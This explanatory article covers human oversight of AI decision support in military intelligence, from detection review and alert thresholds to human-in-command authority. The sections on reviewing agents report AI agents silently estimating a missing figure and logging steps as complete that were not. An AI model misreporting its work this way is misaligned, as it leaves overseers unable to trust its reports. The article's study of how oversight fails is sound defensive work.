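# Human oversight of AI decision support in military intelligence analysis

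## How military intelligence is produced and where AI enters it

Military intelligence is the work of finding out what an adversary has, what it is doing and what it intends, so that a commander can decide how to respond. Armed forces now use AI for parts of this work, such as picking out vehicles in satellite pictures, translating intercepted messages, answering questions from a store of reports, and recommending conclusions or targets. These AI tools are decision-support systems, which process data and offer findings or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. Developers have since moved toward training them on data.

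Human oversight means keeping a person responsible for the final judgment. In *AI and expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. An analyst who uses AI in turn delegates some of both to software, and how much of the result the analyst can check depends on which part of the work the software has done.

### The intelligence cycle

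The ratification draft of Edition B of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* divides intelligence work into four phases: direction, collection, processing and dissemination. A hypothetical example shows how they fit together. A brigade holds the south bank of a river, and its commander wants to know whether the armoured battalion on the north bank will try to cross within three days.

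In the direction phase, the staff break the commander's question, called a "priority intelligence requirement", into narrower ones (is the battalion gathering the means to cross?). They then break those into details small enough to assign to a satellite or a listening post (how many bridging vehicles are in the depot?). Before collection starts, the analysts choose indicators, which are items of information that reflect an adversary's intention or ability to take or reject a course of action. Here they might choose bridging vehicles, fuel lorries, a field hospital and a change in radio traffic.

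Collection comes next. A satellite photographs the depot, a listening post records radio calls, an informant in the town reports that soldiers' leave has stopped, and residents post videos of a convoy.

Processing turns this material into intelligence, and NATO divides it into five steps. Collation logs and groups the material. Evaluation gives each item a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of its content. The evaluator judges the two independently, so that a reliable source does not raise the credibility rating of a doubtful item. The informant's report might get a B2, meaning "usually reliable" and "probably true". Analysis, in NATO's narrow sense, picks out the significant facts, such as the presence of eleven bridging vehicles where there were three last week. Integration combines those facts into a pattern, and in interpretation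 the staff judge what the pattern means, given what they already know.

Dissemination returns the answer to the commander, who usually has new questions by then. In practice the phases overlap, and urgent material sometimes goes out unprocessed, with a warning. Other accounts divide the cycle differently. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) gives analysis its own phase, after a processing phase that covers translation, decoding and sorting.

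### From a finding to an assessment

A satellite picture is data. "Eleven bridging vehicles stand in the depot" is a finding, which any competent person can confirm or dispute by looking at the same picture. "The battalion is preparing to cross" is an assessment, because the picture doesn't show it and the analyst has to infer it from the finding. That inference can be wrong even when the finding is right.

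The numbers in this example are invented. Before the picture arrived, the staff put the chance of a crossing at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. From past experience, they estimate that bridging vehicles gather before nine crossings in ten, but also in six out of ten periods when no crossing follows, because the battalion exercises often. Seeing the vehicles gather therefore raises the odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6), to 1.5 to 4, a probability of about 27 per cent. Even if a detection program gave each vehicle a score of 97 per cent, a crossing would still be unlikely.

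An image of bridging vehicles cannot show how often they would be parked in the open if no crossing were planned. Analysts need context to estimate that figure, here six out of ten. An adversary who wants the brigade to expect a crossing can raise it by parking the vehicles in the open whether or not one is coming. As the figure approaches the nine out of ten expected before a real crossing, the image provides less and less evidence of one, and none once the figures are equal. The absence of fuel lorries counts against a crossing only if the satellite had a clear view of the fuel dump. A report that merely omits them does not tell the commander whether there were none or cloud hid the dump. NATO therefore asks that assessments distinguish known facts, gaps in knowledge and the analyst's own judgment.

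US analysts work under a binding version of this rule. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015 and has since amended it. The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to meet nine "tradecraft" standards. Several apply directly to the river case. An analyst must describe the quality of the sources, including possible deception. The report must distinguish underlying information from assumptions (suppositions that frame an argument or bridge a gap) and judgments (conclusions drawn from both). It must weigh plausible alternatives, such as an exercise, and where appropriate name the indicators that would change the conclusion. Under the directive, analysts also should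 not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong.

### Probability and analytic confidence

An assessment carries two kinds of uncertainty, and NATO gives each its own scale.

| Scale | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Highly likely | More than 90% |
| Probability | Likely | 60–90% |
| Probability | Even chance | 40–60% |
| Probability | Unlikely | 10–40% |
| Probability | Highly unlikely | Less than 10% |
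| Confidence | High | Good information from several kinds of collection; a clear judgment is possible |
| Confidence | Moderate | Evidence open to several interpretations, or credible but without corroboration |
| Confidence | Low | Fragmentary information, or sources of doubtful reliability |

Probability is the chance that an event happens, while analytic confidence is how sound the analyst judges the evidence to be. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) adds that confidence indicates how easily a judgment might change. Two reports can both give a crossing an even chance, one based on months of good coverage and the other on a single rumour. A commander who receives the second report has a reason to wait a day for another satellite pass, whereas one more pass will probably change little in the first.

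In the river case, the brigade's analysts might write that a crossing within three days is unlikely. They would then state in a separate sentence that their confidence is moderate, because an exercise would produce the same pictures. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, since readers may confuse the two. The National Intelligence University, a US government school for intelligence officers, found that analysts made only limited use of explicit confidence levels before the controversy over a 2002 study of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and have used confidence statements inconsistently since.

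Allies also define probability words somewhat differently. "Likely" means 60 to 90 per cent on NATO's scale, 55 to 80 on the American one and roughly 55 to 75 on the British.

### What AI does at each stage

AI was first used where the volume of data is greatest. Wood and colleagues describe models that recognise weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds. If the image is clear, an analyst can check a detection in seconds by looking at it. Objects the model missed are much harder to find, because nothing directs the analyst to the frames they appear in.

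Translation is another common use. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists it among some 300 AI projects that the CIA tested in a year. Checking a translation requires a linguist, because an analyst who cannot read the original can judge only whether the English is fluent, not whether the translation is correct.

Nitzl and colleagues describe deepCOM, a German tool for searching and sorting text that they tried out in an experiment with intelligence students. It relies mainly on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Ordinary keyword search ranks documents by how often the search words occur, whereas deepCOM takes a whole question, recognises different spellings of an Arabic place name, and answers with references to the source texts. It also tags times, places, organisations and people, puts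 the places on a map, and shortens each report to between a third and a half of its length. An analyst can check all of this against the text. Comparing one sentence of a summary with its source is quick, but finding out what the summary left out means reading the whole report, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. The researchers also found that in some settings the model added too much knowledge from its training, so a summary could contain things its source did not.

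Data fusion combines several kinds of source. MetaConstellation, made by the US software company Palantir, takes in satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-tracking data along with social media posts, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. In effect, the analyst's indicators become rules in a program. The US military's Maven Smart System is a similar system. A person can check a fused picture only if the system keeps its provenance, the record of which sources and processing steps produced it. Otherwise, one informant's claim passed on by two units looks like two independent reports. NATO calls this circular reporting and wrote its warning about it for human staffs. Software that merges thousands of items an hour creates more opportunities for it.

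Later in the process, decision-support systems generate and rank courses of action. A staff officer can check the inputs to a ranking, such as distances, fuel and the number of bridges, but has no source document to check whether the top-ranked option is the best one.

Language models are now used for the assessment itself. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as the first written without human involvement. Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and staff are later to run teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He also said that the AI would not do the analysts'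 thinking for them. At the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US military and government, the cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). The CIA is a civilian agency, and much of this is still planned. Armed forces publish less, and Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence services use such processing almost entirely in secret.

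A language model can write "the battalion is preparing to cross" as easily as "eleven vehicles stand in the depot", and in the same tone, but the analyst can check only the second sentence against a source. No document the analyst holds records enemy intent, apart from the rare intercepted order, and even that may be a plant. The analyst can examine the reasoning behind a judgement of intent, including its assumptions, the alternatives it leaves out, and whether it treats missing information as evidence that something is absent. Beyond that, the analyst can only wait for events, and the outcome is limited evidence of whether the judgement was sound, because events with a 27 per cent chance happen fairly often. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give machine-written assessments too much weight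 because they sound authoritative, and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. On analytic bias, ODNI's AI directive, *Artificial Intelligence*, refers readers to Directive 203.

Another article in the same journal, *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), proposes replacing the cycle with a model in which collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time. This would be faster, but it would also remove the handovers between phases, which are the natural points for a person to pause and review the work.

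### Relying too much and too little

Reliance is what a person does with a system's output, whereas trust is what the person believes about the system. People can rely on an output too much or too little.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who forwards the detector's vehicle count every morning without opening the pictures shows this bias. It leads to errors of commission and omission. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when the detector labels a civilian crane lorry as a bridging vehicle and the analyst reports it as one. An error of omission is missing something because the system didn't flag it, as when the detector raises no alert for a bridging vehicle under a camouflage net and the analyst never looks.

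Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, is rejecting an algorithm's output even when following it would give better results. After two embarrassing false alarms, the same analyst might ignore the detector and count by eye, even though the detector still makes fewer mistakes.

The best-documented military case of people acting against correct machine data is the USS Vincennes's downing of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser shot down the airliner while exchanging fire with Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz. All 290 people aboard died, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the system's recordings with the crew's reports. Aegis had correctly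 tracked the aircraft climbing throughout, and it was passing 12,000 feet at about 380 knots when the captain decided to fire. The crew had told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and was descending. The ship's message afterwards also said the aircraft had been descending, and gave its altitude as 7,800 feet and its speed as 445 knots.

Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner, and its designers had never claimed it could identify aircraft types. The crew labeled it an F-14 after an operator saw a transponder code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s and attributed it to the airliner. The investigators concluded that the operator's equipment was still set to receive signals from near the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. They thought another crew member then unconsciously distorted the data to fit the expected attack,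 which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain made his decision about three minutes and forty seconds after first learning of the possible threat. The investigators wrote that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the altitude alone would have changed the decision, but recommended that the ship's large screens show whether an aircraft is ascending or descending.

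The investigators blamed stress and expectation, so the case is not strictly algorithm aversion, though aversion risks the same outcome. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, explores a rival explanation for the altitude reports, that the crew confused the computer-assigned track numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft in the area. If they did, the operators may have read a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft, and trusting the machine more would not have helped them.

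## Human-in-the-loop: an analyst reviews each output

A human-in-the-loop design guards against a machine's errors by requiring a person to review or approve each output before it takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop design, the system proceeds by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* describes missile defence systems that respond to an incoming threat without individual approval, within set limits, once every subsystem shows a green signal.

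Some intelligence also goes out without human review. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces US intelligence from satellite imagery and maps, puts a standard notice on its machine-generated products. NGA director Frank Whitworth explained in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that the notice tells commanders the product "has not been touched by human hands".

Even when a person did review a product, "human in the loop" doesn't specify what that person did. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the usual definitions of the phrase are so vague that they are practically meaningless, and that people use it to make systems sound safe. They want to know who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

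### The steps of a review

Take the river brigade again. A detection program scans each day's pictures of the north bank, and an analyst reviews its alerts.

The program scores every object and shows the analyst only those above an alert threshold that someone chose beforehand. NGA's process also starts with detections, which the agency produces by running collected data through its models, its director told The Cipher Brief. For warning, the agency looks for departures from the usual baseline, but for targeting it must tell combatants from non-combatants. A cluster of unfamiliar vehicles might therefore justify a warning but not a strike.

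The review also depends on what evidence the analyst can see. An alert might consist of a small picture with a box around the object, the label "bridging vehicle" and a score of 97 per cent. The analyst can judge from this whether the object looks like a bridging vehicle, but may need the whole frame, last week's picture of the same spot or the radio intercepts from the depot to judge whether it is one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. A badly designed screen, too little time or poor training can each cause the overseer to miss these cues.

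The analyst can then accept the alert, reject it, request more information (such as another satellite pass) or escalate it to a specialist in engineering vehicles. If the screen offers only "accept" and "reject", the analyst has to put doubtful cases into one of the two. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of people checking an AI program's work, some participants asked for an alternative to approving or rejecting what the program proposed. The researchers had planned to mark each answer as correct or incorrect, but realised partway through that "insufficient information" was a valid verdict on several.

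A useful record of the decision includes the alert, the program version, the evidence the analyst opened, the reason for the decision and the time it took. Without those details, nobody can later tell whether the analyst considered the alert before approving it.

An accepted detection then goes to whoever needs it, such as the author of the assessment, a targeting cell or an ally. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists sharing detections with partners for use in their own tools as a benefit of NGA Maven, the agency's object-detection programme. A recipient told only that "an analyst reviewed this" can't know whether the analyst compared several sources or glanced at a bounding box.

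### Judging again and merely confirming

Suppose one analyst identifies an object in an image with the program's label hidden, and only then checks the label. Another sees "bridging vehicle, 97 per cent" first and looks for a reason to disagree. Both might record the output as "accepted", although only the first analyst identified the object independently.

Research on medical scans suggests that it matters when reviewers see a system's output. Radiologists can come to rely too heavily on software that marks possible tumours. According to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, earlier studies found this effect particularly strong when the marks appear from the start, rather than after the radiologist has made an initial decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accordingly recommend that reviewers write down their own view before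 they see the system's recommendation. This also leaves a record that others can audit.

Judging the picture again uses up some of the time the software saves, so the brigade might reserve this step for alerts that could change the assessment. An inflatable decoy that the program mislabels may also fool a person looking at the same picture, even if the label is hidden.

### What review can and cannot correct

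Three measures describe how much work a detection system leaves to its reviewers. The detection rate is the share of real objects that the system flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless or irrelevant items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real. Precision falls when real objects are rare, so a system with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alerts.

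In an invented example, a program examines 10,000 objects along a river, of which 100 are real military vehicles. Its detection rate is 90 per cent, so it flags 90 of them. Its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, so it also flags 495 of the 9,900 other objects. The analyst receives 585 alerts, of which only about 15 per cent are for real military vehicles.

The review takes 19.5 hours at two minutes per alert and 3.25 hours at 20 seconds. Suppose a careful reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the real alerts and 10 per cent of the false ones, and haste raises the share of false alerts accepted to 40 per cent.

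| Stage | Real vehicles | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from the program | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After careful review | 81 | about 50 | 62% |
| After hasty review | 81 | 198 | 29% |
| After approval of everything | 90 | 495 | 15% |

These results follow from the same odds calculation used for the bridging vehicles. Before review, the odds that an alert is real are 90 to 495. Review multiplies those odds by the share of real alerts that the reviewer accepts, divided by the share of false alerts that the reviewer accepts. This factor is 9 for the careful reviewer (0.9 divided by 0.1) and 2.25 for the hasty one. It is 1 for a reviewer who accepts real and false alerts equally often, so the review only adds delay.

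Whitworth told a conference in 2025 that US Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, choosing and dismissing targets (Breaking Defense, 2025). One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. Spending two minutes on each decision would take about 33 people working at once.

Even the careful reviewer confirms only 81 of the 100 vehicles. The reviewer wrongly rejected nine, and the program never flagged the other ten. Those ten are among 9,415 unflagged objects, roughly one in 940, and checking them all at two minutes each would take about 314 hours. Checking a random tenth would take about 31 hours and find one missed vehicle on average. Repeating this check over many weeks would show the brigade roughly how many vehicles the program misses, though it is a poor way to find them.

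In a civilian parallel, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates efforts to reduce errors in US food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of errors of the types it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review, which could also find errors in unflagged cases, brought 25 there. When the AI flagged all errors of the detectable types, the figures rose only to 21 and 27, and it still could not detect other types.

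### How review fails

Lack of time is the most obvious cause, and reporters have described approvals in Gaza that took about 20 seconds. But more time doesn't always solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly for rare objects. The problem persisted when searchers had to wait before answering, and when an eye tracker was used to show them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

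Reviewing each output is difficult because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Rarity had no significant effect on sensitivity, which is how well searchers can tell targets from other objects. It strongly raised the criterion, which is how much evidence they demand before reporting a target, so they were readier to answer "nothing there". Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The average shift in criterion may be somewhat inflated, since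 smaller studies reported larger shifts. The shift was also larger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and analysts seldom get such feedback.

In the brigade's case, 85 per cent of alerts are false, so a reviewer may drift towards rejecting real vehicles. If 98 per cent of a better program's alerts were real, the reviewer might instead drift towards approving everything, because false alerts would be rare. The search experiments did not test that second case, but the same logic applies.

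Planted targets can help people spot rare real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in one trial in ten. Adding trials with a known target, followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the real targets without a significant rise in false alarms. Further experiments showed that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones, apparently because the planted targets drew attention to their own features. Many countries already require airport scanners to project fictitious weapons into images of bags. An intelligence unit could plant pictures of bridging vehicles among its alerts, but this would probably do little to help analysts spot missile launchers.

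Review also fails when the analyst has no independent evidence. If the analyst sees only the cropped picture that the program classified, a shadow or decoy that caused the program's error can mislead the analyst too. Circular reporting in a display that combines sources can make this worse, because the analyst then checks a claim against repetitions of the same claim.

Finally, the system may have narrowed the options before the analyst's review begins. Suppose planning software ranks three likely crossing sites and the adversary intends to use a fourth. An analyst who checked the ranking's inputs would not discover the omission. A participant in research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had the same complaint about an AI program that cited its sources: "We can only validate by the path they go through".

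### Reviewing agents that work in many steps

The CIA plans to use teams of AI agents, which would give analysts much more to check than a box marking an object in an image. An agent might search a store of reports, read and translate some of them, count the vehicles in a photograph and write a paragraph about what it found. An error in any step can end up in the paragraph.

People still do much of the checking of AI agents' work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, which found that 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before human intervention and 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. The research on how well people check this work comes from civilian settings, chiefly programming and web searches, so it can only suggest how well intelligence analysts would do it.

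Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies using a web-browsing agent, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In one task, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of twelve attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of those three worked out the correct answer.

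The researchers then tried different ways of presenting the agent's work. People correctly judged only 39 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they saw a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

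The final study built the checklist into a more polished display. Participants found errors faster, but overall accuracy barely changed, at 77 per cent against 73 on the ordinary display. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 on the ordinary display. The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed to the higher confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own log, so they also appeared beside steps that the agent had wrongly reported as complete.

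In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied where checking fails. They asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes produced code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such cases. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

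In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers did some checking beyond the mandatory test, but in 23 it was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. An analyst could similarly test an agent's vehicle count by giving it a picture with a known number of vehicles.

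Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A visible failure also seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so that result is tentative.

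Reviewers appear to miss more after a long run of approvals. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one routine permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 13.6 per cent of the testers blocked it. The figure was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting an automated check to replace these approvals, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an analyst would. The decline within sessions nonetheless fits the research on rare targets.

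People may pay more attention when they review fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people reject 3 per cent of an agent's requests to approve a single action but 39 per cent of its proposed plans, although plans may simply contain more to disagree with. Experienced users also seem to extend their oversight beyond the final check. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the authors' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

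Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem grows over time, because people who mostly supervise agents lose the skills and attention that supervision requires. They propose regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors. They also recommend that organisations track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and keep the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. They acknowledge that some of these measures amount to workplace surveillance. The measures are intended for overseeing agents, and the paper does not test them together.

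### When a reviewer adds accuracy

Reviewers catch some machine errors, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points to cases in which human operators succeeded. But adding a person doesn't reliably improve on the machine. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when the AI outperformed the people and to gain accuracy when it did not. Measured rates at which soldiers follow wrong advice also vary.

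Anthropic's experiment shows why a reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the reviewer's value. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of all 1,053, but only six (about 5 per cent) of the 116 that the check missed. A reviewer adds most by catching what the machine misses, which is more likely when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks.

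Suppose that 40 of the roughly 50 false alerts left after the brigade's careful review are civilian crane lorries, which look like military vehicles from above. A second analyst with the same pictures might accept them all again, leaving precision at 62 per cent. A third analyst, who has read an informant's report that a contractor is repairing the quay and has a list of where the lorries park, can reject all 40 in minutes. A better detector could not have supplied that list. If the third analyst keeps every real vehicle, precision rises to about 89 per cent.

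Separate information can also mislead, as the transponder code misled the crew of the Vincennes. An analyst using the parking list needs to know how old it is and who supplied it, because an adversary who learned of the list could park bridging vehicles among the lorries.

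## Human-in-command: authority over how the system is used

The brigade's analyst judges one alert at a time. Someone else chose the alert threshold, the stretch of river that the program scans and the number of analysts on duty, and those choices limit what even a perfect analyst can find. A human-in-command design assigns those choices to a person who has the authority to decide whether, when, where and within what limits the brigade uses the system, and who is accountable for that use.

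### Where the term comes from

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, called for a "human-in-command approach" to AI in 2017. Its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, wanted people to decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which tasks they hand over to it. Her examples were jobs, care and medical decisions, though the committee also listed warfare among its concerns.

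An expert group appointed by the European Commission then defined "human-in-command" alongside "in the loop" and "on the loop" in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), and the Commission repeated the definitions in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Human-in-the-loop means human intervention in every decision cycle, which the group considered "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while designing the system and monitor it in operation. Human-in-command means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide "when and how to use the system in any particular situation". They may decide not to use it at all, set how much discretion its users keep, or make sure that someone can override its decisions.

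These definitions overlap. Changing a program's design counts as being on the loop, while ensuring that someone can override a single decision counts as being in command. Military writers usually leave design out of "on the loop" and mean only the monitoring of a running system. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission drew a useful principle from them: the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A brigade that no longer reviews every alert should therefore test its detector more.

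Later writers have blurred the terms further. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, reserve human-in-command for final authority over a system's objectives, and name defence as a field that needs it. Yet their example is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's safety predictions for a clinical trial. That researcher is in the loop, because their role is to review the system's outputs, however senior they are.

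### What armed forces call it

Military texts mostly use other terms. The developers of the Future Combat Air System, a European fighter programme, tested the EU expert group's assessment list and found it fully applicable. But according to the FCAS Forum, they concluded that the programme needed "Meaningful Human Control, either in-the-loop or on-the-loop". The law firm CMS reports that the European Defence Fund also requires meaningful human control in projects involving autonomous weapons, and NATO's Science and Technology Organization uses the same phrase, according to Nordic Defence Sector. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It governs autonomy in weapons, so it offers little guidance on software that counts lorries for an intelligence assessment.

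Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees compliance with the ministry's ethical principles for AI, according to the UK Defence Journal. The post resembles the human-in-command idea, but an officer responsible for a whole organisation is unlikely to know whether fog is impairing a particular brigade's detector that week.

The idea behind human-in-command is much older than AI. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out orders. Human-in-command applies the broader concept of command to software, so that the person with authority over its use also answers for it.

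Human-in-command is close to the established military concept of command responsibility, the legal doctrine that can make commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. How far the law holds commanders liable for software mistakes is a separate question. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, uses the term more loosely to describe commanders who have ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI target recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". It adds that Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but does not yet define an operational standard.

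In mission command, a style of leadership that goes back to the Prussian army, the commander explains what to achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. NATO's definition, as quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, calls for "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". A brigade commander might tell the chief of intelligence, "I need a day's warning of a crossing." The chief can work out what that requires and say so if it is impossible. A detection program can't do either, so somebody has to turn the request into an area to watch, a detection threshold and a duty roster. A commander who uses such a program therefore has to give it quite detailed instructions while still leaving people room to use their judgement.

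### What the commander decides

The river brigade's commander should first decide which uses to permit. Wood and colleagues discuss intelligence processing and target nomination separately because they raise different problems. The commander might allow the detector to count vehicles for the warning assessment but forbid anyone to pick targets from its output. One vehicle wrongly identified as a bridging vehicle in a count of eleven hardly changes the assessment, but on a target list the same error could lead to an attack on a crane lorry and its driver. The limits on use must stay attached to the data, because a count made for a warning can easily end up in a targeting cell's database.

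The commander also decides which data the program may analyze and which areas it may cover. Suppose engineers tested the program only on summer pictures of open ground. The commander could permit it on the north bank in clear weather, exclude the town, and require a new test when snow falls. Nobody knows the detection rate outside the tested conditions, so a lack of alerts there is very weak evidence that no vehicles are present.

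The reviewers' workload also needs a limit. At two minutes per alert, one analyst can review 240 alerts in eight hours without a break. The commander has to decide what happens to the 241st. It could wait until morning, go to a second analyst, or go out marked as unreviewed. If nobody decides, the analysts will probably work faster and let through more false alerts.

Some outputs need a second source. A single picture is enough to report that eleven vehicles are in the depot, but the commander could require an intercepted message or an informant's report before anyone writes that the battalion is preparing to cross. A second program examining the same picture wouldn't count, because a decoy could fool both.

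The commander also needs a rule for suspending the system. Each week, the staff could run the detector on 50 pictures of known vehicles, taken under current conditions, and suspend it if it finds fewer than 40. A detector that still finds 90 per cent of vehicles would fail this test about once in a hundred weeks, while one that has fallen to 70 per cent would fail about nine times in ten. The staff could run an extra test after a software update, or when a new satellite or a new kind of camouflage comes into use.

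Finally, the order should state who is accountable for what. The commander might be accountable for setting the limits, and the chief of intelligence for keeping to them. An analyst who reviewed an alert carefully shouldn't be held accountable for a threshold that hid ten other vehicles.

### Setting the alert threshold

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many needless reviews are worth one more detection. Let *p* be the probability that an item is real, *c* the cost of a needless review and *m* the cost of a miss. Forwarding the item wastes a review if it is harmless, which gives an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. Withholding it causes a miss if it is real, which gives an expected cost of *pm*. Forwarding is better when *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or

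*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*).

If missing a vehicle is as bad as 19 needless reviews, the brigade should forward anything with a probability above 1/20, or 5 per cent. Engineers can estimate *p*, but they cannot find *m* in their data. *m* depends on what the brigade would do with the warning and what would happen without it, and those are matters for the commander.

The rule requires a real probability, and a detector's score of 97 per cent may not be one. To convert scores into probabilities, the staff have to compare past scores from similar conditions with what the objects turned out to be.

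In the earlier example, the program examined 10,000 objects, of which 100 were real military vehicles. The table compares the original threshold with a stricter one.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| Real vehicles flagged | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| False alerts | 495 | 99 | 396 |
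| Total alerts | 585 | 174 | 411 |
| Precision | 15% | 43% | 28 points |
| Review time at two minutes each | 19.5 hours | 5.8 hours | 13.7 hours |
| Real vehicles not flagged | 10 | 25 | 15 |

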